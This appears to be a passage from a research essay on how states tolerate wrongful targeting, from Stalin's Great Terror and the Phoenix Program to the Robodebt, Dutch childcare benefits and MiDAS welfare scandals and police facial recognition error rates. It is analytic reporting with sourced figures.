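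Stalin's government took more care to avoid errors in 1930, when it was seizing kulaks, than it did later in the Great Terror. In February 1930 the Politburo warned officials that seizing ordinary "middle" peasants as kulaks, which had happened in a number of places, would make it harder to collectivise agriculture. The secret police checked tax records when peasants complained that they had been put in the wrong class. During the Great Terror, relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month insisting that someone was innocent, and the government set up no commission to investigate them. Better records in 1930 may explain part of the difference. Another reason seems to be that the government needed the middle peasants for its new collective farms, so seizing them by mistake harmed the government itself.

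In 1937, wrongful arrests also led to further wrongful arrests. Interrogators tortured prisoners until they named accomplices, often friends or casual acquaintances. In Novosibirsk, one confession implicated five more alleged conspirators. If each of those had named five others, and so on, the fourth round would have produced 625 names. An officer who ignored the names risked arrest as a sympathiser. Some officers chose victims for their large apartments, which the NKVD could take over.

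E. P. Salyn', the first NKVD chief of Omsk in this period, is said to have protested against the quotas at the Moscow meeting. The source for this claim did not attend the meeting and is wrong about when Salyn' was arrested. But Salyn' did lose his post on 23 July, and the NKVD arrested him no earlier than 10 August. His successors oversaw the elevenfold increase in executions.

### How the campaign ended

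After several extensions of the original four months, the Politburo halted the troikas' work on 15 November 1938. A resolution two days later abolished them, ended the mass operations and put arrests under prosecutors' control. The Hoover Institution's *Fall*, a later chapter of the same biography, reports that the resolution accused NKVD officers of making arrests on trivial grounds or none, forging documents and relying entirely on confessions. It blamed this on enemies who had infiltrated the NKVD and protected their real accomplices while arresting innocent people. Yet it approved of the operations' overall results and said that the purge of spies and saboteurs was not finished.

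Ezhov had helped to draft it. Within about a week he had lost control of the NKVD to Lavrentiy Beria, who had many of Ezhov's people arrested. The campaign stopped quickly almost everywhere. But in Crimea 770 people were shot on 28 and 29 November, and the regional chief, who had taken part in shooting 553 of them, was under arrest by the end of December for continuing the killings.

Stalin said he was ending the operations because "local excesses" had come to his attention, Gregory notes in *Russia's re-Stalinization*. The Hoover Institution chapter regards this explanation as blame-shifting and concludes that the operations ended, as they began, according to a central plan. The commission that drafted the resolution took a month longer than it might have, so that the operations could finish first. *Stalin's Restoration of the "Socialist Legality" in Chechen-Ingushetia (1938-1940)* links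 the winding down to Beria's arrival in August, and cites other historians' view that foreign and domestic political factors forced Stalin to adjust.

Stalin had expected innocent victims from the start, and none of these accounts describes him discovering in November 1938 that there were too many. The errors became an official reason to stop only once he wanted to stop, and they then helped him get rid of the men who had carried out the repression.

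### Phoenix

Democracies have run error-prone campaigns too, at least abroad. In the Phoenix Program of the late 1960s and early 1970s, the United States and South Vietnam tried to identify the Viet Cong's secret political organisers in the villages and kill them, capture them or persuade them to defect. They also set quotas and kept computerised files on suspects.

Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used those files in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (2007). Theories of rebellion usually assume that joining is dangerous and staying at home is safe, so they struggle to explain why anyone joins. Kalyvas and Kocher argue that staying at home in Vietnam was often unsafe, because Phoenix harmed many people who had no part in the insurgency, while actual members could get the organisation's help in hiding. If they are right, Phoenix weakened the link between conduct and punishment that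 rule by fear depends on.

The files are weaker evidence about the exact error rate, because the agencies that chose the targets also decided who counted as a confirmed member. They might have recorded a bystander killed in a raid as an enemy, or not recorded the death at all.

### When does error cost the ruler?

Indiscriminate shelling and bombing are an extreme form of error, because the attacker hardly tries to tell enemies from anyone else. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Much of this fire was meant to harass and was close to random, so the comparison resembles an experiment. After the shelling, insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Villages that suffered more deaths or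 destruction did not respond with more attacks.

In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas reached the opposite conclusion. They used the American military's regular assessments of who controlled each hamlet, the smallest unit of settlement, to track how control changed after bombing in 1969. American planes tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were already strong, which could make bombing look less effective than it was. To correct for this, they tried matching bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, as well as other statistical methods. With every method, they found that bombing moved hamlets towards Viet Cong control.

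Both results may be right. Lyall counted attacks, while the Vietnam study measured control, and insurgents have little need to attack a village they already run. The wars also differed. The Viet Cong could offer an angry villager protection and a local government, while Chechen insurgents in those years were weaker and had less to offer. The Chechen study better isolates the effect of violence because the shelling was closer to random, but it provides less evidence about what the villagers came to want.

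Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the effect also depends on how strong the ruler remains. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019), Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov traced eight decades of political behaviour in communities that had suffered to different degrees in the famine of the early 1930s. Stalin's grain seizures and collective punishments caused the famine, which killed over three million people. While Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, the communities that had suffered most behaved more loyally than others. When that threat weakened, they opposed Moscow more. A ruler can therefore see no backlash for years, and it may arrive when he is least able to deal with it.

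Stalin seems to have worried about something like this. Gregory and colleagues point out that a ruler who wanted to deter people would have publicised the terror, whereas the NKVD made arrests at night where it could and told families that relatives it had shot were in prison. In the kulak campaign, officials checked soldiers' mail and protected soldiers' families from seizure as far as possible. The state was willing to make mistakes about peasants but tried to make fewer about those with relatives in the army.

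Stalin's regime took much less care with the officers themselves. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, by Alexei Zakharov and Konstantin Sonin, analyzes a dataset of Soviet generals. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy, officers who were younger, or who had reached high rank at an early age, were more likely to be purged. Zakharov and Sonin think Stalin was removing able men who might one day threaten him, not reacting to a particular plot. The summary says the study provides the first systematic evidence that the terror directly contributed to the Red Army's failures after the German invasion in 1941, but it doesn't estimate how much.

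These arrests may not have been false positives by Stalin's own standard. If he counted any capable general as a potential threat, his police were finding the right people. But he needed those generals four years later. The harm came from a foreign army, not from the victims' families, so a study of domestic backlash would have missed it.

### From human perpetrators to machines

The Soviet record is strong evidence that wrongful targeting need not stop a campaign. A tool with a precision of 8 per cent would have met Stalin's 5 per cent standard. But Stalin tolerated false positives only among people who could not hurt him, and his enforcers were very dependable in other respects. They met their quotas, asked for permission when they went 50 over, and mostly stopped within days when told to. He might have accepted a machine that arrested the wrong people, but he would not have accepted one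 that kept making arrests after the order to stop on 17 November.

Human enforcers also made errors easier for the regime to tolerate. Interrogators extracted confessions that made wrongful arrests look correct on paper. Officials knew, without a rule for every case, that a soldier's family was a more dangerous target than a priest. A machine could mistakenly target the ruler's own supporters as readily as anyone else unless someone had thought to exclude them. When Stalin wanted to end the campaign, he could blame NKVD officers. A ruler could perhaps blame a machine's programmers, but he would find it harder to accuse the machine itself of conspiracy.

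Relying on people gave the victims little protection. The order allowed regional chiefs to make fewer arrests than their limits, so a chief with scruples could have spared some people. Most did the opposite, out of fear, ambition or conviction. Refusal mattered less in this campaign than in Leipzig, and replacing the officers with obedient machines might not have raised the number of deaths by much, but it would have removed any possibility of an officer objecting as Salyn' did.

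The historical record is also biased towards campaigns that rulers survived. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991 and kept meticulous files, so historians can count its victims region by region. If a ruler's mistaken arrests turned the army against him in the second month, the campaign would leave few records, and historians would probably classify the episode as a coup. Successful cases therefore make error look safer than it was. Even Stalin's campaigns came after he had broken the organised opposition and taken control of the police. A much lower rate of error could bring down a ruler who has not yet done either.

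## What do automated welfare scandals show about the errors states accept?

Benefits offices do much milder work than the secret police, but machines already make some of their decisions. In the 2010s, Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan each automated part of the search for people who had claimed too much. All three demanded money from tens of thousands of people on grounds that later proved invalid, even though these people could vote, sue and talk to newspapers.

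### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services designed to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which divides a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in the year and assumes they earned that amount in each one.

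Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13, earning nothing and claiming benefits. Her income for the year is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), averaging implies that she got A$175 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming. She receives a bill for A$2,275 although she owes nothing. Averaging can also be too lenient. If she had claimed all year and hidden her wages, she would owe A$5,525, but averaging would put the debt at A$4,550.

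The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, explains that students were especially exposed because the tax and academic years do not coincide. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. These figures do not give an error rate, because some of the 433,000 might still have owed something if their debts had been calculated properly.

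The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It continued until November 2019, when the government announced it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Tribunal members had rejected averaging in numerous cases before then, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government could lose one person's case and keep averaging everyone else's income.

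### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a harsh rule did more damage than any miscalculation. The state paid parents an advance towards the year's estimated childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest themselves and be able to prove they had done so. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by legal experts who advise the Council of Europe, explains that the tax administration read the law as "all or nothing". A parent who could not document the hours of care or her own contribution had to repay the entire year's allowance, even if she had acted in good faith.

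Some parents received an allowance of about €30,000 a year. Suppose one of them could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share. The Dutch rule required her to repay the full €30,000, while a proportionate rule might have required about €500. Demands could go back five years, so a parent with the same gap each year could owe €150,000. One mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, received a letter demanding €125,000. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, quoted her when he presented its report.

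Officials used a machine-learning model to help choose which applications to examine. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used citizenship as one of its indicators, so it flagged applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that this was discriminatory and broke European privacy law. Where officials treat any discrepancy as fraud, the people they check most often will look the most fraudulent. If officials then used these findings as new training examples, the model would have flagged the same people even more often.

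Officials also suspected whole groups. In 2013, after a criminal ring was found to have defrauded the benefits system, the government came under pressure to act and set up a special anti-fraud team. While investigating one childminding centre, officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents. The team assumed that 80 per cent of recipients were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", but the investigation eventually found no fraud. If the assumption had been right, acting against everyone would have made sense to anyone who thought wronging an honest family was less than four times as bad as missing a fraudster.

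Between 2012 and 2019 the tax administration classed 25,000 to 35,000 recipients of the allowance as guilty of malice or gross negligence, and a review found this unjustified in 94 per cent of those cases. Some of these people may still have been at fault, because the 94 per cent includes cases in which officials failed to record their reasons properly or to tell the parents what they were.

In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Some parents had won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed to the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing reading until 23 October 2019. By then lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had taken up the parents' cause. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

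### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes software that compared people's claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, which is Robodebt's method over a shorter period. Anyone who seemed to have earned money while claiming benefits then got a questionnaire.

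MiDAS found claimants guilty of fraud by default if they did not answer its questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 by post. It did the same to those who explained their claim by ticking "I needed the money", even if they also denied giving false information on purpose. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of judging. Many claimants may never have seen the questionnaire. The emails told people to check their online accounts without mentioning fraud, and the software kept posting letters to addresses after earlier ones had been returned. It also reopened claims from the previous six years, so some of the people it contacted had stopped claiming long before.

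One of the plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The identical figures suggest that MiDAS had averaged her wages. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Cole says she never received the questionnaires, though someone had often logged into her account. During her bankruptcy she agreed to a judgment in which she admitted fraud, so her case shows how the method produced a debt but does not establish that she was innocent.

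The best error figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of 62,784 of its own fraud findings that nobody had appealed, reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. An earlier review of a smaller set of cases had put the error rate at 93 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

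In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, whatever the person had done. More of the computer's cases probably rested on unanswered questionnaires, in which case the gap between 85 and 44 per cent overstates what the investigators contributed. Investigators could also repeat the computer's mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals about halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement.

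Michigan Public (2022) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud. Claimants sued in April 2015, and Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (FOX 17, 2016) says local television had been reporting on the false accusations for a year by the time of the state's April 2016 audit.

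After the switch-off, the agency kept collecting debts that MiDAS had already created. It took money from one plaintiff's wages and tax refund until July 2016. In January 2017 it went to court to stop another plaintiff from clearing her debt through bankruptcy, and about a month later it overturned the fraud finding against her.

### Why the errors lasted

Some officials may not have known about the errors. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director of the Michigan agency in 2014, testified that she was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS, despite the bad press. An agency that writes to outdated addresses will receive few complaints. In the Netherlands, parents could complain only through a call centre, and staff seem to have had instructions from 2013 not to help them. But ignorance cannot explain why Robodebt ran for almost three years after it became a public controversy.

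There is better evidence that officials knew about errors and accepted them. The Dutch anti-fraud team itself assumed that a fifth of the people it acted against were honest. When the Dutch law was being drafted, the Council of State's advisers warned against passing it without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The Council for the Judiciary worried that such a clause would add to the courts' workload by leading to frequent appeals. Parliament passed a very narrow clause and did not widen it until 2020. Legislators had at least been warned that the law would treat some people too harshly.

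States could accept errors so easily partly because the burden of proof fell on claimants. In all three systems, the agency made an allegation on thin evidence and the claimant had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips or receipts from years earlier. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the inquiry's verdict that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

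This changes the cost of a false positive, C_FP in the earlier rule for when to act. Let D be the sum an agency wrongly demands, k the chance that the person contests it and wins, h what that dispute costs the agency, and c the share it collects from everyone else. Then, counting only money:

C_FP = k × h − (1 − k) × c × D

Suppose an agency wrongly demands $2,000 from each victim. Suppose also that 7 per cent of victims fight the demand successfully, at a cost to the agency of $1,000 each, and that the agency collects half of what it demands from the others. The agency's average cost per false positive, C_FP, is then $70 − $930, or −$860. The agency gains $860 from the average mistake, so it has no financial reason to avoid mistakes.

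Michigan's figures show that a lack of appeals is weak evidence that an agency's fraud findings are sound. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total. Nobody appealed the other 93 per cent, but reviewers later reversed about 70 per cent of those cases.

The formula leaves out what happens if the victims eventually win as a group. Michigan said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024. The state might have had to pay more if the class action had not been limited to people from whom it first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment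 fraud*).

Such costs also arrive late and may not fall on the officials responsible. In a separate lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court held that Moffet-Massey and another supervisor were immune. It reasoned partly that the plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed within 30 days. The two contractors that helped build the system settled with the four remaining plaintiffs for $180,000, and both said they would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

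The burden of proof probably explains more than ignorance or indifference alone, because it contributes to both. It keeps complaints from reaching officials and makes the errors they do know about easy to ignore.

### Refusal in an office

Staff at the Michigan agency had been limiting fraud findings before MiDAS existed. CSG, the contractor that managed the project, recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture", in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive for the claimant. The project also had other aims, such as faster and better decisions, but CSG's recommendation is a rare written example of a contractor proposing a machine partly because it considered the people doing the job too lenient.

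This also affects how reliable software must be to replace employees. A manager who wanted more fraud findings was comparing MiDAS with employees who hesitated to make them, and could prefer software that was wrong most of the time, at least until the lawsuits began.

Some people inside the agency objected after automation too. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees MiDAS used to find fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". The same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says it is unclear whether he gave this advice to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both. Geskey was a defendant, so he had reason to stress his doubts. He later drafted a letter in which the agency defended the automated decisions to the federal Department of Labor, which had found them unlawful.

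Other employees told Moffet-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015. By then, MiDAS had been running for almost two years, and the claimants had filed their lawsuit four months earlier.

In 2017, the Dutch tax administration's chief legal adviser wrote a memo, later known as the Palmen memo, about serious problems in the childcare benefits system. Officials left it out of the file where it belonged and out of factsheets they prepared for the responsible minister in 2019. Parliament received a version without the most important passages in October 2020 and the full text that December, more than a year after the highest court had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule.

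These objectors wrote memos and gave advice, which their superiors could ignore. A caseworker who thinks a penalty is too harsh can decline to impose it, and if many caseworkers do the same, the policy fails whether or not their superiors agree. MiDAS usually made its findings at night, in batches, and a case went ahead unless somebody intervened, so a caseworker who objected could no longer protect a claimant by doing nothing. Dividing up the work made intervention harder. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection, and the staff who prepared bankruptcy cases put the files together without checking whether the fraud findings were valid.

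But human discretion should not get too much credit. Dutch officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule for years, and judges upheld it. Michigan's investigators signed thousands of findings that were overturned on review. Automation removed a protection that existed in Michigan, but the Dutch tax administration may have had much less of it to begin with.

### Simple rules, in democracies

Robodebt and MiDAS followed crude, fixed rules, and only the Dutch selection model learned from data. A modern AI system might avoid many of the averaging errors, because it could request weekly wage records from employers, read a claimant's explanation and notice that a student had stopped work before claiming. But it would not fix a rule under which a missing receipt costs a family €30,000, and it might apply that rule to more families.

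These systems' errors were also systematic. MiDAS treated every unanswered questionnaire the same way, so it would have scored very well on a test of consistency. This made the errors easier to undo, since reviewers with the authority to do so could reverse a whole category of findings at once.

The cases are also little evidence of how accurate staff would have been on their own. In the year to September 2016, mostly after the automated system was switched off, judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the Michigan agency's decisions that reached them. People tend to appeal when they have a good case, so this overstates the error rate for all decisions. Some of the appeals may also have concerned earlier automated decisions, but the rate still does not suggest that staff judged cases carefully.

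All three practices ended because judges, journalists, an ombudsman, federal regulators and others outside the agencies had some power over those agencies. In the Dutch case, the Venice Commission (2021) concluded that the mechanisms of the rule of law did "eventually" work. A government that controlled the courts and the press could keep the burden of proof on its citizens for much longer, but it might not tolerate the same errors in policing or war.

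The scandals are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only cases that outsiders managed to expose. A system that made fewer mistakes, or made them about people with no lawyers, might never have prompted a review that could measure its error rate. States can also keep using a system after it is exposed. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency still used MiDAS years after the switch-off, when it awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace it.

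## How often do facial recognition and targeting tools err in use?

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for photographs on file. Each comparison produces a score for how alike the two faces are. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports only the pairs that score above it. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people the police want but also reports more strangers who look like them.

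*Police use of facial recognition*, a British government guide, distinguishes three kinds of search. In live facial recognition, cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist of wanted people. In retrospective facial recognition, police start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, and search a database of custody photographs. In operator-initiated searches, an officer photographs someone in the street with a phone.

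The number of false alerts depends on how many faces the police scan and how long their list is. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people in a fraction f of comparisons. A passer-by who is not on a list of N people then has a chance of 1 − (1 − f)^N of causing a false alert, which is close to N × f when f is tiny. If M such people walk past, the police should expect about M × N × f false alerts, so doubling either the crowd or the list roughly doubles the number of false alerts.

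### Live cameras in London

On 6 January 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned an estimated 18,285 faces in Ilford, east London, against a watchlist of 16,843 people, according to its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). That is about 308 million comparisons. They led to 12 alerts and seven arrests, and the police classed all 12 alerts as true.

The force's results for a whole year are also good. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true and that they led to 962 arrests. The cameras scanned more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. A passer-by's risk of causing a false alert was therefore about one in 300,000, or 0.0003 per cent, for each scan. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs to know the precision, the share of alerts that are true,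 which was about 99.5 per cent.

Later figures are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces, and police have elsewhere put the number of faces that year at 4.2 million. That is one false alert for every 250,000 to 350,000 faces. South West Londoner calculated from deployment records that 0.56 per cent of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5 per cent in 2020. The 2020 figure may be based on very few alerts, since seven false alerts out of eight would give the same percentage.

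When wanted people are rare, most alerts can be false even if the error rate per face is low. Between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at busy London railway stations. The system produced one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Its rate of false alerts per face was lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but the trial cost more than £320,000 and no alert led to an arrest.

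The published figures provide little information about false negatives. The Metropolitan Police immediately delete the biometric data of passers-by who are not wanted. This protects privacy, but if the software misses a wanted person, the police presumably delete that person's data too, so nobody can count the miss later. The count of false alerts is also slightly less reliable than it looks. In Hammersmith on 8 January, the police recorded one of their eight alerts as true but "unconfirmed", and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) uses the same category. An unconfirmed alert presumably counts as true because someone compared two pictures and thought they matched.

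A government that watched for many more people than London did would get more false alerts at the same threshold. If London's watchlist had about 16,800 names throughout 2024–25, the ten false alerts came from about 50 billion comparisons, or one in every five billion. With a list 100 times as long, the same crowd and threshold would produce about 1,000 false alerts. The government could raise the threshold to avoid these, but it would then miss more of its real targets.

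### Choosing a threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known laboratory tests. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines its error rates for a given list size and threshold, and an accuracy figure means little without both. For several years the best algorithms have missed well under 1 per cent of people in NIST's searches of good-quality police mugshots. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including one with a list of 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors in a border-control test by more than 40 per cent since 2025. But a ranking doesn't show how often an algorithm errs, and a 40 per cent cut could mean a fall from 1 per cent to 0.6 or from 10 per cent to 6.

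The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. However, unless a minimum similarity score is set, a search for someone who is not in the database returns a list containing only other people.

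The table applies the laboratory's error rates to 10,000 imaginary searches. The suspect is in the database in half of them.

| Threshold | Suspects in the database whom the search misses | Searches for absent suspects that return a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 405 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 135 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 655 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 1,630 |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 80 more suspects, but 125 more searches return the wrong person. The change is worthwhile if missing a suspect is at least 1.6 times as bad as getting a wrong lead. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds only 25 more suspects and adds 520 searches with wrong leads, so a miss would have to be about 21 times as bad. Somebody outside the laboratory has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because the laboratory can measure only what each setting does.

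Real searches are harder than the test. Most of the volunteers' pictures were sharp and well framed, unlike much CCTV footage. The national database also holds over 100 times as many images as the test did, about 19 million according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs' national council raised the threshold for a possible match in late 2024. It had learned that the software made more mistakes about women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and within weeks the council reversed its decision.

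Three-quarters of the leads had disappeared. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 per cent of the real matches. Either most of the lost leads were wrong, or police images are so much worse than the laboratory's that real matches often get low scores. Finding out which was true would have required following up a sample of the lost leads.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system now uses. But the Home Office says the system finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software did so in 99.0 per cent of searches at a threshold of 0.80, and in more at lower thresholds. The police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, a range in which wrong leads become common.

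### Whose faces match wrongly

At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found that 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database returned a stranger. The figure was 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. It was 9.9 per cent for Black women, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. The software was also wrong more often about people under 42. At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no strangers, but it missed 13 per cent of Black people who were in the database, compared with 9 per cent of white people and 2 per cent of Asian people.

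A false match harms the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would wrongly come up as the top match if searches followed the demographic make-up of recent arrests in England and Wales and the threshold were 0.70. Asian men were about 7 per cent of those arrested but would be 27 per cent of the wrong top matches, while Black women were 1 per cent of those arrested but would be 9 per cent of the wrong top matches. White men were 69 per cent of those arrested but would be only 29 per cent of the wrong top matches. The laboratory also notes that the mix of people police search for can affect who comes up more than the software's bias does.

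The Home Office says it has bought a new algorithm, made by Idemia, that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It published the laboratory's findings in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier.

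There is less evidence on live cameras. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, but the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40 per cent and every passer-by was equally likely to cause a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about 1 per cent of the time. If the share was half, the figure would be about 5 per cent. A watchlist with many Black people on it will also produce more false alerts about Black passers-by, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The eight cases therefore do not prove that the software is biased, but the small sample is not enough reason to dismiss them.

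### From a match to an arrest

Police in Britain may not treat a match from a custody-photograph search as evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigator checks them again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a 2026 report on how well this works by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, warns that less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. The inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately.

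About a third of officers in a Home Office survey published with the inspection were wrong or unsure about whether a match counted as evidence of identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered, so the true share could be quite different.

By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database, according to the police chiefs' documents. This is weak evidence that none had happened. Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their searches, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two had audited the correct number. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed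 to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says that facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests in Britain, and names Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours.

Officers can also fail to correct a false match from live facial recognition. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, near London Bridge. Officers held him for about 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

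Police in the United States have jailed people because facial recognition software wrongly matched them to a suspect. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurred image from a shop camera to his old driving-licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. Later that year the city's police chief, James Craig, said that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if officers used it on its own. That was a rough estimate from older software and poor pictures, and it presumably covered many suspects who were not in the database, but it is far worse than the laboratory result, in which the right face came first in 99.9 per cent of searches. In January 2025 a *Washington Post* investigation counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people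 after a software match with no independent evidence tying them to the crime. The count of wrongful arrests is a minimum, because police often do not tell defendants that they used facial recognition.

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph taken in the street with government records and returns a name and immigration status. According to 404 Media, the app draws on about 200 million images. At the error rate implied by London's figures, one false match in five billion comparisons, a search of all 200 million would produce a false match for about 4 per cent of people who were not in the database. ICE's error rate may be higher or lower, depending on its software and match threshold.

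In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony that agents had scanned the same woman twice and received two different names, both wrong. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the app has fewer safeguards than British searches do. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the agency, said ICE officials had told his staff that they treated a match as "definitive". He also said an officer could disregard even a birth certificate showing that the person was American.

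### Moscow and Xinjiang

Moscow's authorities have connected facial recognition to a network of well over 100,000 cameras, including those in the metro. A 2023 Reuters investigation reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police detained some of them in the metro before a demonstration began.

The European Court of Human Rights examined one such arrest in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this on social media, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The software had identified the right man, so any accuracy test would have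 counted the match as a success.

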